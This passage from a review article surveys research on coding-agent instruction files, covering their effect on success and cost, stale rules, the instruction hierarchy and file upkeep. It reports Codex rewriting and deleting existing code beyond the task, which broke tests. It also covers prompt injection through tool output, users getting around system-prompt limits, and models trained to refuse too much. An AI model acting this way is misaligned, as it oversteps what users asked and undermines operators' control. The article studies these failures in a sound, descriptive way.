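Only the changes in time and output tokens are statistically significant. Lulla and colleagues didn't calculate what the runs cost. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, but the median task used about 40 times as many input tokens as output tokens, and input tokens didn't fall. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a file can speed Codex up than that it lowers the cost.

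The study also doesn't show that the agent did the same work in less time, because the researchers did not test the resulting code. They looked at 50 outputs to check that each contained a real attempt at the task. An agent that skipped a test run or left out a special case would pass that check, and it would also finish sooner and write less.

Lulla and colleagues suspect that the file saved time by describing the project's structure, which left the agent less to explore. The ETH Zurich results are evidence against this explanation, because overviews didn't help any agent reach the relevant files sooner. Khatri's experiment didn't show the saving either. Codex averaged 32 tool calls per task in all three conditions, and its time and output tokens varied by no more than 3.8%. But Khatri used a newer model and far fewer tasks, and put the file in the user's prompt instead of letting Codex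 load it.

Khatri found one case where a file seems to have saved time. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without context, 2.44 times with AGENTS.md and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text in the wiki. Its average time fell from 2,689 seconds without context to 2,066 with AGENTS.md and 2,032 with the wiki.

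This result is promising but weak. Khatri found it by looking through the data afterwards, it covers only five tasks, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Codex showed no such saving, and Claude Code was 82 seconds slower with context on the Firebase library. Still, the warning gives the agent information that an overview usually doesn't. An agent can find files with a quick search, but it may learn that the tests are slow only by waiting for them.

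### Does it matter what the rules say?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules help an agent about as much as carefully chosen ones, and that prohibitions help while positive instructions can do harm. They collected 25,532 rules from 679 files on GitHub and tested samples of them with Claude Code and Opus 4.6.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked. The researchers first ran every task three times without rules and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice, since rules could plausibly make the agent more or less likely to solve these. They then ran those 58 tasks with different contents in CLAUDE.md.

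| Contents of CLAUDE.md | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Best practices the researchers chose | 63.8% |
| Three community files drawn at random | 63.8% |
| The most popular community rules | 60.3% |
| The popular rules with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Only files originally written as CLAUDE.md | 56.9% |

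Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters more than their content, perhaps because any instructions lead the model to work more carefully. No single one of the seven rule sets scored significantly higher than having no rules. The claim that rules help is based on all seven scoring higher, which would be unlikely if each had an independent 50% chance of doing so (p = 0.008).

But the seven comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same 58 runs without rules. If those runs went badly by chance, every set of rules would look helpful. This may well have happened. In the next experiment, the researchers ran the tasks without rules three more times, and the agent solved 60.3%. Two of the seven sets beat that figure, one matched it and four fell below it. Random rules may have matched the curated ones because neither had much effect.

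That second experiment also varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. The success rate stayed between 59% and 67% and didn't fall with more rules. This is reassuring for teams with long files, but the success rate doesn't show how many of the 50 rules the agent followed.

The claim about prohibitions comes from a test with 18 curated rules and 35 tasks. The researchers removed one rule at a time and looked for changes in success of more than 5 points. Removing any one of three rules lowered success, and all three were prohibitions, against refactoring unrelated code, installing new dependencies and modifying unrelated files. Removing the ban on refactoring had the largest effect of any rule, with the agent solving seven fewer tasks. Removing any one of four other rules raised success, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style or handle edge cases.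 Removing any of the other 11 made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a prohibition only matters when the agent is about to go wrong, whereas a positive instruction adds work to every task. This is plausible for bug fixes, where a small change is usually enough. They acknowledge that the same prohibitions might not help with tasks that need broader changes.

The statistical evidence for the split is fragile. The p-value is 0.029 with the 5-point threshold, but 0.25 with a 10-point threshold and about 0.13 with none. Other results in the paper also fit the split poorly. When the researchers applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved, the ban on new dependencies was among the three rules that did worst, with four failures, though about two of the 17 tasks would have failed by chance. When given sets of ten rules, the agent solved 63.8% of tasks with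 rules about tools and process and 60.3% with safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions.

Zhang and colleagues also left project-specific rules, such as where to find an API key, out of their experiments because those rules wouldn't transfer to other repositories. Such rules made up nearly 65% of those they collected, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent benefits from knowing a project's build command. A rule's content can matter when the rule conflicts with the task, as when Codex lost about a third of its score under Dhuri's rules file.

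### Why the studies seem to disagree

The four studies asked different questions, and some of their apparent disagreements disappear once the tasks, the files and the measures are compared.

| Study | Tasks | What the agent received | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 438 issues, bug fixes and features | Complete files, generated or by developers | Tests passed, steps, cost |
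| Lulla and colleagues | 124 small code changes | Developers' files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose | Time, tokens |
| Khatri | 17 medium or complex changes | Developers' files, or a wiki | Tests passed, time, tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58 bug fixes of borderline difficulty | General rules, without facts about the project | Tests passed |

The largest apparent conflict over success rates is between the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where rules raised success by up to 13.8 percentage points, and the ETH Zurich study, where success barely changed. Much of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues used 58 tasks, so their gain amounts to eight more solved tasks. They report that rules made no difference to tasks the agent always or never solved, so across all 500 tasks the gain would be 1.6 points. A difference that small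 would not have stood out from chance in the ETH Zurich study.

Khatri suggests that earlier results differ because tasks that are hard for one agent may be easy for another. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were of borderline difficulty for only one of them. This finding is useful to a team testing its own file, because tasks that its agent always or never solves can't reveal an effect. But it doesn't explain the disagreement between the earlier studies. Khatri describes the ETH Zurich study as a test of Claude agents and contrasts it with Lulla and colleagues' test of Codex, but two of the four ETH Zurich agents were Codex. Lulla and colleagues also didn't measure correctness, so the two studies don't conflict on that point.

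The disagreement about effort is harder to dismiss. Both groups ran Codex on a version of GPT-5.2 with files written by developers. Lulla and colleagues saw output tokens fall, while Gloaguen and colleagues saw reasoning tokens, steps and cost rise. This may be partly because Lulla and colleagues used smaller tasks. The fixes in CTXBench, which Gloaguen and colleagues used, averaged 119 changed lines and reached 1,973. The choice of files may also matter, since Lulla and colleagues kept only those that described the project and its conventions. If the files in CTXBench asked for more testing, agents that followed them would have had more to do.

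### Rules that tests do not check

Supporters of context files can reply that these experiments measured the wrong benefit. Many rules exist to keep a project consistent, and code can pass every test without following them. The pnpm rule, McMillan's marker comment and the Django testing rule from Dang and colleagues' study are examples.

For rules like these, we would expect the success rate to stay the same even if the agent followed the file perfectly. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether agents solved the tasks, and they leave effects on security and code efficiency to future work. They now advise including only specific instructions that add to what is already in the repository. The pnpm rule might qualify, but a project that uses pnpm normally contains the file where pnpm records installed versions, and an agent that notices this file may not need the rule.

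This reply doesn't apply to everything in a typical file. Developers write overviews so that agents can find the right code, and advice such as "handle edge cases" so that the code works. It is fair to judge those lines by whether agents reach the right files sooner and pass tests, and the evidence that the lines help is weak. Testing a convention requires checking directly whether agents follow it more often with the rule than without it.

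The reply also changes how to interpret the 20% extra cost. A team may want its agent to run the linter and the tests before every submission, even when the first draft was correct. Those checks can improve a benchmark score only if they change the final code, but part of the extra cost pays for work the team requested.

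## What does an agent do when a rule is outdated or conflicts with another?

When the code has changed but the instruction file hasn't, agents usually follow the outdated file, sometimes even after noticing the mismatch. Developers train models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others when instructions conflict, but models follow this ranking inconsistently. The ranking also can't resolve a conflict between two lines of the same file.

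### Following an outdated file

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradicted their code. In one, the file required `print` for status messages while every existing module used `logging`. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. There were 16 kinds of choice, and for each kind, some projects swapped which convention was in the file and which was in the code, so an agent's own preference for one convention couldn't explain the results.

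Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted each project four times, twice as it stood and twice with a remedy described below, for 320 runs in total. Without the remedy, the new code matched the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%), the existing code in 4.2%, and neither in the rest.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were wrong. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies.

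In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, although the task only asked for a new feature. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, 17 of the 20 runs failed them. In one, the tests import a type that Codex had replaced with plain text constants.

The tests passed in all the other runs, including those where the new code followed a different convention from the rest of the project. A team that relied on its tests would therefore have noticed most of the rewrites but not the inconsistent code. These agents would have scored about 90% on a test of compliance, above most of the rates measured for correct rules. This may be because the agent had to print or log its messages somehow, so it couldn't forget the rule the way it can forget to add a marker comment.

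Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues found the same behaviour earlier in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026). In 39 trials on two harnesses, agents always followed a written coding standard over code that contradicted it. They did so even when the standard required worse code, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In Xu and Wu's experiment, however, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. The two studies used different tasks and probably different model versions, so it's unclear what caused the difference.

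Mohammadi and colleagues also compared an outdated standard with having no standard:

| What the agent had | Decisions written the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| Only the code, which used the better form | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse form | 0% |

The paper concludes that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. The experiment supports deleting the outdated lines. But deleting the whole file would also remove the rules that are still correct, and the first two rows suggest that this could be harmful, because agents often failed to pick up a convention from the code alone.

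### One sentence that favours the code

In their experiment, Xu and Wu raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% by adding one sentence to the user's global instruction file. They used it to tell the agent to follow the existing code's conventions wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. Neither agent rewrote existing code, all 160 runs passed the tests, and both agents reported conflicts every time.

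Xu and Wu attribute the agent's original preference for the file over the code to training, because developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, while the agent reads the code through a tool. They think the added sentence works because it is also an instruction, so the agent can follow the code without disobeying an instruction.

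The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. An agent might follow "use print" over existing code because the line is a command and the code isn't, regardless of the channel each came through. The added sentence would work in that case too. A more direct test would deliver the same file as tool output, or paste the code into the user's message, and check whether the agent's choices changed. Mohammadi and colleagues left open whether the agent's choice depends on authority, the form of the text or the order of reading.

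### What the sentence would cost

Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was outdated and the code was right. In many teams' projects, the code is outdated instead, because the team writes a new convention into the file and then converts the old code over the following months. In the meantime, the agent is supposed to follow the file.

Xu and Wu's experiment gives a fairly good idea of what would happen. They tested each kind of conflict in both directions, and they describe nothing in the files or the code that marked the file as the older source. A project moving from `print` to `logging` would look much like one of their projects in which the file required `logging` and the code used `print`. With the sentence in place, agents would probably write `print` most of the time, adding to the code that the team is trying to replace.

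Rules that the code already breaks aren't rare. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) when the rule was written, usually in older code, and nearly all stayed broken. They interpret many of these rules as descriptions of the architecture a team wants. The 18% doesn't show how often such rules would do harm, because one old violation is enough to count a rule as broken even if the rest of the code follows it.

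The harm could be much greater with a security rule. If a file bans building database queries from raw user input but the older code does it, an agent that follows the code over the file could copy the vulnerability. The agent might instead obey the ban because it treats it as an order rather than as documentation. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Xu and Wu suggest that harness makers put the rule in their own system prompts, so that users get it automatically. This would also extend the rule's drawback to every project in the middle of a migration. A more cautious version would keep only the second half of the rule, which asks the agent to report conflicts. A developer could then decide which source was wrong. This might help with Codex in particular, since it almost never reported conflicts unprompted. But the experiment didn't test the two halves separately, and reporting alone wouldn't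 stop the agent from writing the outdated form first.

Xu and Wu also distinguish rules, such as running the tests before a commit, from descriptions that a model could check against the code. The two are often worded alike. "Use print for status messages" looks like an order even if its writer was only recording what the code did. A team can make the rule clear by writing that new code must use `logging` even where older files use `print`. Because that instruction covers the exact case, a general instruction to favour the code should also be less likely to override it.

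### The order of priority among sources

The trained ranking that Xu and Wu refer to is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues formalised in 2024. In its basic form, the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank text returned by tools. The hierarchy applies only when instructions conflict, and its main purpose is to protect against prompt injection. For example, an agent that reads an email containing the line "forward all invoices to this address" should treat the line as part of the email, not as an order.

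OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's system for resolving conflicts between instructions, called the chain of command. Each instruction has an authority level, and the model should prioritize the letter and spirit of higher-level instructions. OpenAI's own safety limits come before anything a developer or user requests, and tool output has no authority of its own.

OpenAI trains models to follow this order by giving them conflicting instructions and rewarding the correct choice. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. A model may fail because it can't carry out the higher-ranked instruction, even if it ranked the instructions correctly. It may also learn to refuse too much, because refusing is an easy way to avoid violations. Training on the paper's data raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to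 94.1%.

Where a context file stands in this order depends on how the harness delivers it.

| Text | How it reaches the model | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Root file in Claude Code or Codex | User message | Below the system prompt, level with the user's request |
| Main context files in Gemini CLI | System prompt | Above the user's request |
| Subfolder files in Gemini CLI and Hermes | Tool output | Below the user's request |
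| Any file the agent opens itself | Tool output | Below the user's request |

Under the last two rows, a team that moves a rule to a subfolder so that it loads only when relevant also moves it to the lowest rank, level with a web page. Rules in AGENTS.md get the same rank when CLAUDE.md only tells the agent to read that file. The agent may well follow the rule anyway, since no higher instruction contradicts it and the user's file pointed to it. But a model trained to distrust commands in tool output may ignore it.

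Claude Code introduces the contents of CLAUDE.md with a statement that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior", which gives the file more weight than its place in a user message would suggest. Codex adds no such statement, but it followed outdated files even more often than Claude Code did, so an agent can follow outdated files without that emphasis.

### How well models keep to the order

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. All three work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. In some tests, the user tried to get around a limit set by the system prompt, for instance by asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt banned the word "example". In others, a tool returned text with an unauthorised instruction, such as an order to switch languages or close other customers' support tickets. The table gives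 the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked source.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models averaged 96.6% and 98.3% in control tests without a conflict, so most failures came from the conflict rather than task difficulty. The benchmark appeared in July 2026, before the models Xu and Wu used. It covers single requests rather than long sessions.

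Some limits held much better than others. System prompts that kept the model to a permitted topic prevailed 97.1% of the time and bans on one particular tool 89.5%, but bans on all tool calls prevailed only 53.2% of the time. An operator who wants an agent to inspect things without changing them might write such a blanket ban.

Firmer wording improved compliance. When McCauley and colleagues told the model to ignore attempts to override the system prompt's rule, and closed loopholes such as encoded answers, average compliance on a matched set of direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. On the other test, a detailed warning about instructions in tool output raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, though Qwen 3 235B hardly improved.

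Real agents often get instructions from more than three sources, including other agents, company databases and saved notes. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed ranks can't cover these cases and proposes stating each source's rank in the input. Its benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 42.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 39.5%, despite scoring above 99% on conventional tests with two ranks. An elaborate list of which file outranks which is therefore unlikely to work reliably.

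The order of the text can also undermine the ranking. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions, changing how they were delivered but not their wording. In both Qwen model families, putting an instruction in the system prompt didn't protect it if it came first. This is a problem for operators because the system prompt normally comes first.

A second model that checks the agent's work may miss such failures. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges often preferred answers that obeyed the user but broke the system prompt. On a group of simple tests where such conflicts were frequent, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

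### Two files, or a file and a request

In a small experiment separate from their main benchmark, Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different parts of a coding agent's input. They then swapped the rules so that a preference for one rule wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for its source. Across 916 runs, the system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied as the sources agents followed most often. Tool descriptions came next and skill descriptions last.

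The tie doesn't match the formal hierarchy, which puts the system prompt above the other two. The latest instruction also doesn't automatically take precedence, since the user's request came last in the input and only tied. The experiment used only four pairs of rules and nine older models, and only six of those models individually showed the overall order. It provides stronger evidence that a rule in a skill description may be overridden by one in the project file than that the top three sources are equal in general.

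An agent's choice between conflicting instructions may depend as much on what they require it to do as on where they come from. When Yang and colleagues quoted bans on AI contributions in AGENTS.md, agents almost always followed the request for a fix instead.

There is less evidence about which of two equally ranked files an agent will follow. McMillan found no effect from a conflicting AGENTS.md, but Claude Code by default ignores that file when there is also a CLAUDE.md, so it may never have loaded the conflicting line. Xu and Wu added a sentence about which source to follow to the user's global file, which both harnesses place before the project file, and it usually prevailed over the project's conventions. This suggests that an explicit statement about which source to follow can matter more than which file comes later. A developer with two conflicting files would still do better to remove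 one of the conflicting lines.

### Two reasonable readings of one file

Ranking sources cannot resolve a conflict between two lines that the same person wrote in the same file. Dhuri's study gives an example involving idempotency keys, which guard against duplicate requests. One line of the rules file requires every request handler "that can be retried (webhooks, payment calls)" to reject requests without such a key. Another requires the agent to implement exactly what each task specifies.

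Suppose the task is to add a web address where patients can book an appointment by sending a name and a time. The task doesn't mention a key.

The agent rejects any booking sent without the key, so every existing app that sends only a name and a time stops working. It applies the first rule because a patient's phone may resend a booking if the connection drops, which means the handler can be retried. It treats the webhooks and payments named in that rule only as examples. It also reads the instruction to do what the task asks as a limit on which features it builds, not on how safely it builds them.

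The agent leaves out the idempotency key because the rule names webhooks and payment calls, and a booking is neither. The task also specifies what patients send, and requiring an extra field would change that. Without the key, a booking that is resent after a dropped connection may create two appointments.

The file's rule for ambiguous cases doesn't settle this one. It requires the agent to choose "the strictest reading consistent with the task" and not to invent scope. An agent could cite "strictest" to justify requiring the key, or "consistent with the task" to justify omitting it. Making the key optional would keep the existing apps working and protect those that send one, but it would break the first rule as written and still add something the task didn't request.

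The file's author could prevent the conflict by listing the routes that need a key, or by stating that safeguards must not change a request format that the task specifies. The author could also tell the agent to ask when two rules conflict, but this works only if someone is available to answer.

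## How much upkeep do instruction files need?

Agents mostly follow an instruction file even when it no longer matches the code, so somebody has to keep the file correct. In public repositories, developers add rules much more often than they remove them. Few of the file paths and function names in these files are out of date at any one time, but there is less evidence about the rest of their contents, such as descriptions of how a team works. The most detailed record of upkeep covers six weeks in one person's repository.

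### How the files grow

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, split the context files of 1,867 public repositories into 247,694 individual instructions and tracked each one through its project's history. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's recorded history. Excluding large rewrites, each commit that changed a file added an average of 4.7 more instructions than it removed. The median file had 39 instructions in its latest version.

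Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had already described this pattern of frequent small additions and few deletions. The two studies aren't independent, though, because Chakrabarti started from the earlier study's list of repositories.

About 67% of instruction losses came in commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Chakrabarti compared 52 files before and after their first such rewrite. The median file lost 73% of its instructions, then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. But the faster rate is relative to a much smaller file, and ten commits later the median file was still 61% smaller than before the rewrite.

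Many developers say they change rules to correct an AI agent's mistakes, but one study found that few rule changes in public projects did so. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 users of AI code editors such as Cursor. Of these, 78% gave correcting AI errors as a reason for changing their rules, and nearly half said they add rules when the AI gets something wrong. The study also classified 504 rule changes from public projects. Only 6% corrected an AI error, while more than half extended the rules to new parts of a project or gave the agent background knowledge.

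Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember the errors better because errors are frustrating. The two figures may not conflict, since the survey let people choose several reasons. Someone who made only one edit in twenty to correct a mistake could still choose that reason. A commit message also might not mention the mistake that led to the edit.

In both sources, developers rarely clean up their instruction files. In 22 of the 32 corrections, they added a rule instead of editing or deleting an existing one. Only nine of the 504 changes removed obsolete or redundant rules.

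### Why old rules stay

The longer an instruction has been in a file, the less likely a developer is to delete it individually. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why the rule is there. If developers mainly deleted rules that had become obsolete, deletion should become more likely with age. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits this explanation. From how the deletion rate declines with age, Chakrabarti estimates that developers will never individually delete about three quarters of all instructions.

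It is hard to test whether a rule is still necessary, because rules can overlap. If two lines both lead the agent to run the tests, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both does. To rule out every such interaction, a team would have to test every combination of rules, and a file with 39 rules has about 550 billion combinations. Nobody needs to be that thorough, and recording the reason for each rule makes most of the testing unnecessary. For example, a developer who knows that a rule works around a bug in one version of a library can delete the rule after upgrading.

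Few files record such reasons. Chakrabarti found them in 0.9% of instructions, while according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 26% of instructions give a reason. The figures probably differ because they use different definitions of a reason. "Don't edit this file, a script overwrites it" explains the rule but doesn't record the incident that led someone to write it. Only 10.8% of the repositories in that census cite an incident or other evidence anywhere.

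Chakrabarti tested whether comments help with upkeep. An agent wrote instructions for a second model and could learn what they should contain only from that model's failures. After 51 rounds, the instructions were 1.4% larger than a reference set when the agent could attach comments about why it had added each one, and 211% larger when it couldn't. The second model never saw the comments. They didn't make the instructions more effective, since the second model met 44% of the hidden requirements in both cases, compared with 86% under the reference instructions.

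A smaller test used real context files from 11 repositories, and models judged how well an agent followed them.

| Version of the file | Instructions, on average | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team rewrote it | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the team rewrote it | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by an agent without comments | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by an agent with comments | 92 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is measured against the team's own rewrite. Pruning with comments gained 2.1 points over leaving the file alone. The table gives stronger evidence against making large cuts than it does for making careful ones.

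Chakrabarti also claims that files grow until agents become "non-functional". The repository data don't show this, because they don't measure how well agents worked. A file may also grow because its project grows.

### Contradictions and other defects

A new rule can contradict an old one that its author has forgotten. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) looked for this and five other defects in the context files of 100 popular repositories. A language model flagged contradictory instructions in 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of them. In the inkline project's file, one line tells the agent to put components in `packages/ui/components` and another tells it to create them in `packages/components`.

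Of the 16 files with confirmed contradictions, 13 had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 of all 100 files. This is consistent with contradictions building up as files grow, but larger projects might have both longer files and more complicated rules.

By the researchers' count, 91 of the files had at least one defect, but that number overstates how serious the problems were. The most common defect, found in 58 files after manual checking, was repeating style rules that a linter or formatter usually covers. The 42 long files counted as defective only because they exceeded the length Anthropic advises, and little evidence supports that advice. Contradictions are more serious because the agent can't follow both instructions.

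Developers had never edited 24 of the files after creating them, although work on all 24 projects had continued. Two had more than 1,500 later commits. But an unedited file isn't necessarily wrong. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) examined 367 context files and found that those left unchanged through more commits did not have more unresolved references. The date of the last edit is therefore a poor way to find files that need attention.

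Many teams also have to keep several files consistent. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that 42% of popular repositories with instruction files have them in more than one format. A team that changes a rule has to change it in each file. Six of the pull requests that dos Santos and colleagues read were meant to combine the guidance into a single file.

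### How often files are wrong about their code

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing checker for README files on 612 context files from 356 repositories. The checker picks out names that look like functions, file paths or other parts of the code, then searches for each one in the current code and in the code from when the context file first appeared. A name counts as outdated if it is in the older version but not the current one.

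The program flagged at least one name as outdated in 23% of the repositories, but only 1.3% of the 18,048 names it could verify. An affected repository typically had just one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be real errors. Many of the others were ordinary words that the program had misclassified as code. The real share of affected repositories could therefore be well below 23%, although the program can't detect outdated names for code that didn't exist when the file first appeared.

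Ghimire and Damian found a similarly low error rate for file and folder paths. Of 41,090 paths in context files, about 5% didn't exist, but many of these were examples or build outputs. After reviewing a sample, they estimated that 2.2% of the paths were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. Slightly more than half of the wrong paths were already wrong when somebody wrote them, and some of these named folders from a planned layout that nobody had built.

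About one in 100 of the initially correct paths became outdated each month. At that rate, a project with nine paths, the median number, would get one outdated path in roughly eleven months. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the outdated paths, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still uncorrected when the study ended, usually about two months after they became wrong. A path that nobody fixes immediately may stay wrong for a long time, so it makes sense to run an automatic check whenever the code changes. Treude and Baltes point out that their method needs little more than a text search and can run with a project's other automated tests.

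These low rates apply only to names that a program can look up. The import rules that Ghimire and Damian checked in some of the same projects were much less accurate. A script can't easily check a sentence about how a team reviews code or what a tool does.

### Six weeks in one repository

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records agent failures in a private repository, mainly between 4 September and 15 October 2026. The repository contains text files for the author's job applications, language study and deadlines, along with small scripts. Three agent tools edited it every day under a shared AGENTS.md. The author's policy was to add a written rule or an automated check for every mistake that might happen again.

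The record has 118 failures. Outdated documentation was the largest group with 48, followed by false statements from agents with 20. Only four were rule violations. But two audits on 14 October produced 35 of the 48 outdated items, so this ranking depends on when the author looked. Without those 35, outdated documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures, fewer than the false statements.

New kinds of outdated statements kept appearing. The author added a check that related files change together, and then found wrong counts of skills and scripts. After the author added a check for those counts, references to retired script names turned up. Each check stopped the kind of error it was designed for, but another kind appeared within one to nine days.

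Across all types, 39 fixes were followed by another failure of the same kind, and 8 by at least a week without one. For the other 71, less than a week had passed or the records didn't show whether the failure had recurred. Some fixes also caused trouble. For example, a background process meant to stop agents from editing old copies of files sometimes created conflicts while agents were working.

The rules grew much as Chakrabarti's study would suggest. AGENTS.md went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, until the author added a check that limited its size. The text then moved into skills and subfolder files, and the total kept rising:

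| Point in the study | Words in all rule files |
|---|---|
| Start | 4,921 |
| Day 18 | 17,366 |
| Day 20, after the author cut it by hand | 11,877 |
| Day 41 | 15,122 |

A limit on the main file therefore reduced what every session loaded, but not what the author had to maintain.

### How much an automated audit finds

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also had a model audit the documentation once a month. To measure how much this audit missed, the author took a copy of the repository from just before a round of corrections that fixed 47 outdated statements, and planted 20 more errors in it. The author then ran the audit on the copy three times with each of three models.

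| Model | Outdated statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |

Opus may have done worse than Sonnet on the real statements because it had Haiku read the files. In every run, at least 93% of the findings were correct.

Repeating the audit had limited benefit because the runs tended to miss the same statements. Three Sonnet runs together found 64% of the statements, but would have found about 87% if each run had an independent 50% chance of finding each one. Twelve of the 47 statements were missed by all nine runs. Together, the audits found 30 of the 37 cases where two current files contradicted each other, but only 2 of the 5 errors that were visible only in the project's history.

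Even the 50% may be too high for other repositories, because 22 of the 47 statements in the answer key came from an earlier audit by a model, so the key favours statements that models can find. The planted errors were even easier to find, so a team that tests its audit only with planted errors would probably overestimate how well the audit works.

### Replaying old failures

A rule can also become unnecessary because a newer model no longer makes the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. To test this, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one identical except for the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy, for 30 runs.

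| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left counts of skills outdated after adding one | Automated check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Put an em dash in a cover letter | Automated check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleted unsaved notes with a git command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
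| Estimated at least twice the real running time | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

Three of the five failures didn't recur even without the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can outlast the problems that led to them, but only one of these three results, the reversed decision, directly tests a written rule. In that case, the agent read the latest entry first with or without a rule telling it to. The ban on em dashes was in the instructions in both copies, so that comparison tested only the additional check. The agent never tried the destructive git command, so the hook had nothing to block.

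The agent declined the estimation task because another rule required it to put off nonessential work near a deadline. The same rule stopped one of the runs on skill counts. The copies contained old deadlines, but the computer's clock showed the real date, so replays like these need a clock set to match the copy.

On the older Sonnet 4.5, the agent did attempt the estimates. It overestimated in two of three runs without the written rule and two of three with it, so there was no sign that the rule had ever helped.

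Three runs are too few to justify deleting a rule. No failures in three attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 71%. The original failures happened on Claude Opus models and in Google's Antigravity, not on an earlier Sonnet. The agent may have avoided a mistake because Sonnet 5.5 is newer, because it is a different kind of model, or because the reconstructed task lacked whatever caused the original failure. One person also designed the repository, wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay. The useful part of the study is the method, which another team could apply to its own rules.

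### The tasks and the time they take

Together, these studies suggest five recurring tasks for whoever maintains an instruction file. Hardly anyone has measured how much time they take.

| Task | When it comes up | Evidence on the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | The project grows, or an agent repeats a mistake | Files gain 4.7 instructions per commit; no times |
| Check statements against the code | Files, commands or practices change | A script can check names; one model audit finds about half of outdated statements |
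| Resolve contradictions | A new rule meets an old one | A person has to review them, since 12 of 28 flagged cases were false alarms |
| Retest rules | The model changes | 30 short runs took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55 |
| Delete rules | A rule becomes obsolete or redundant | Developers seldom do it; no times |

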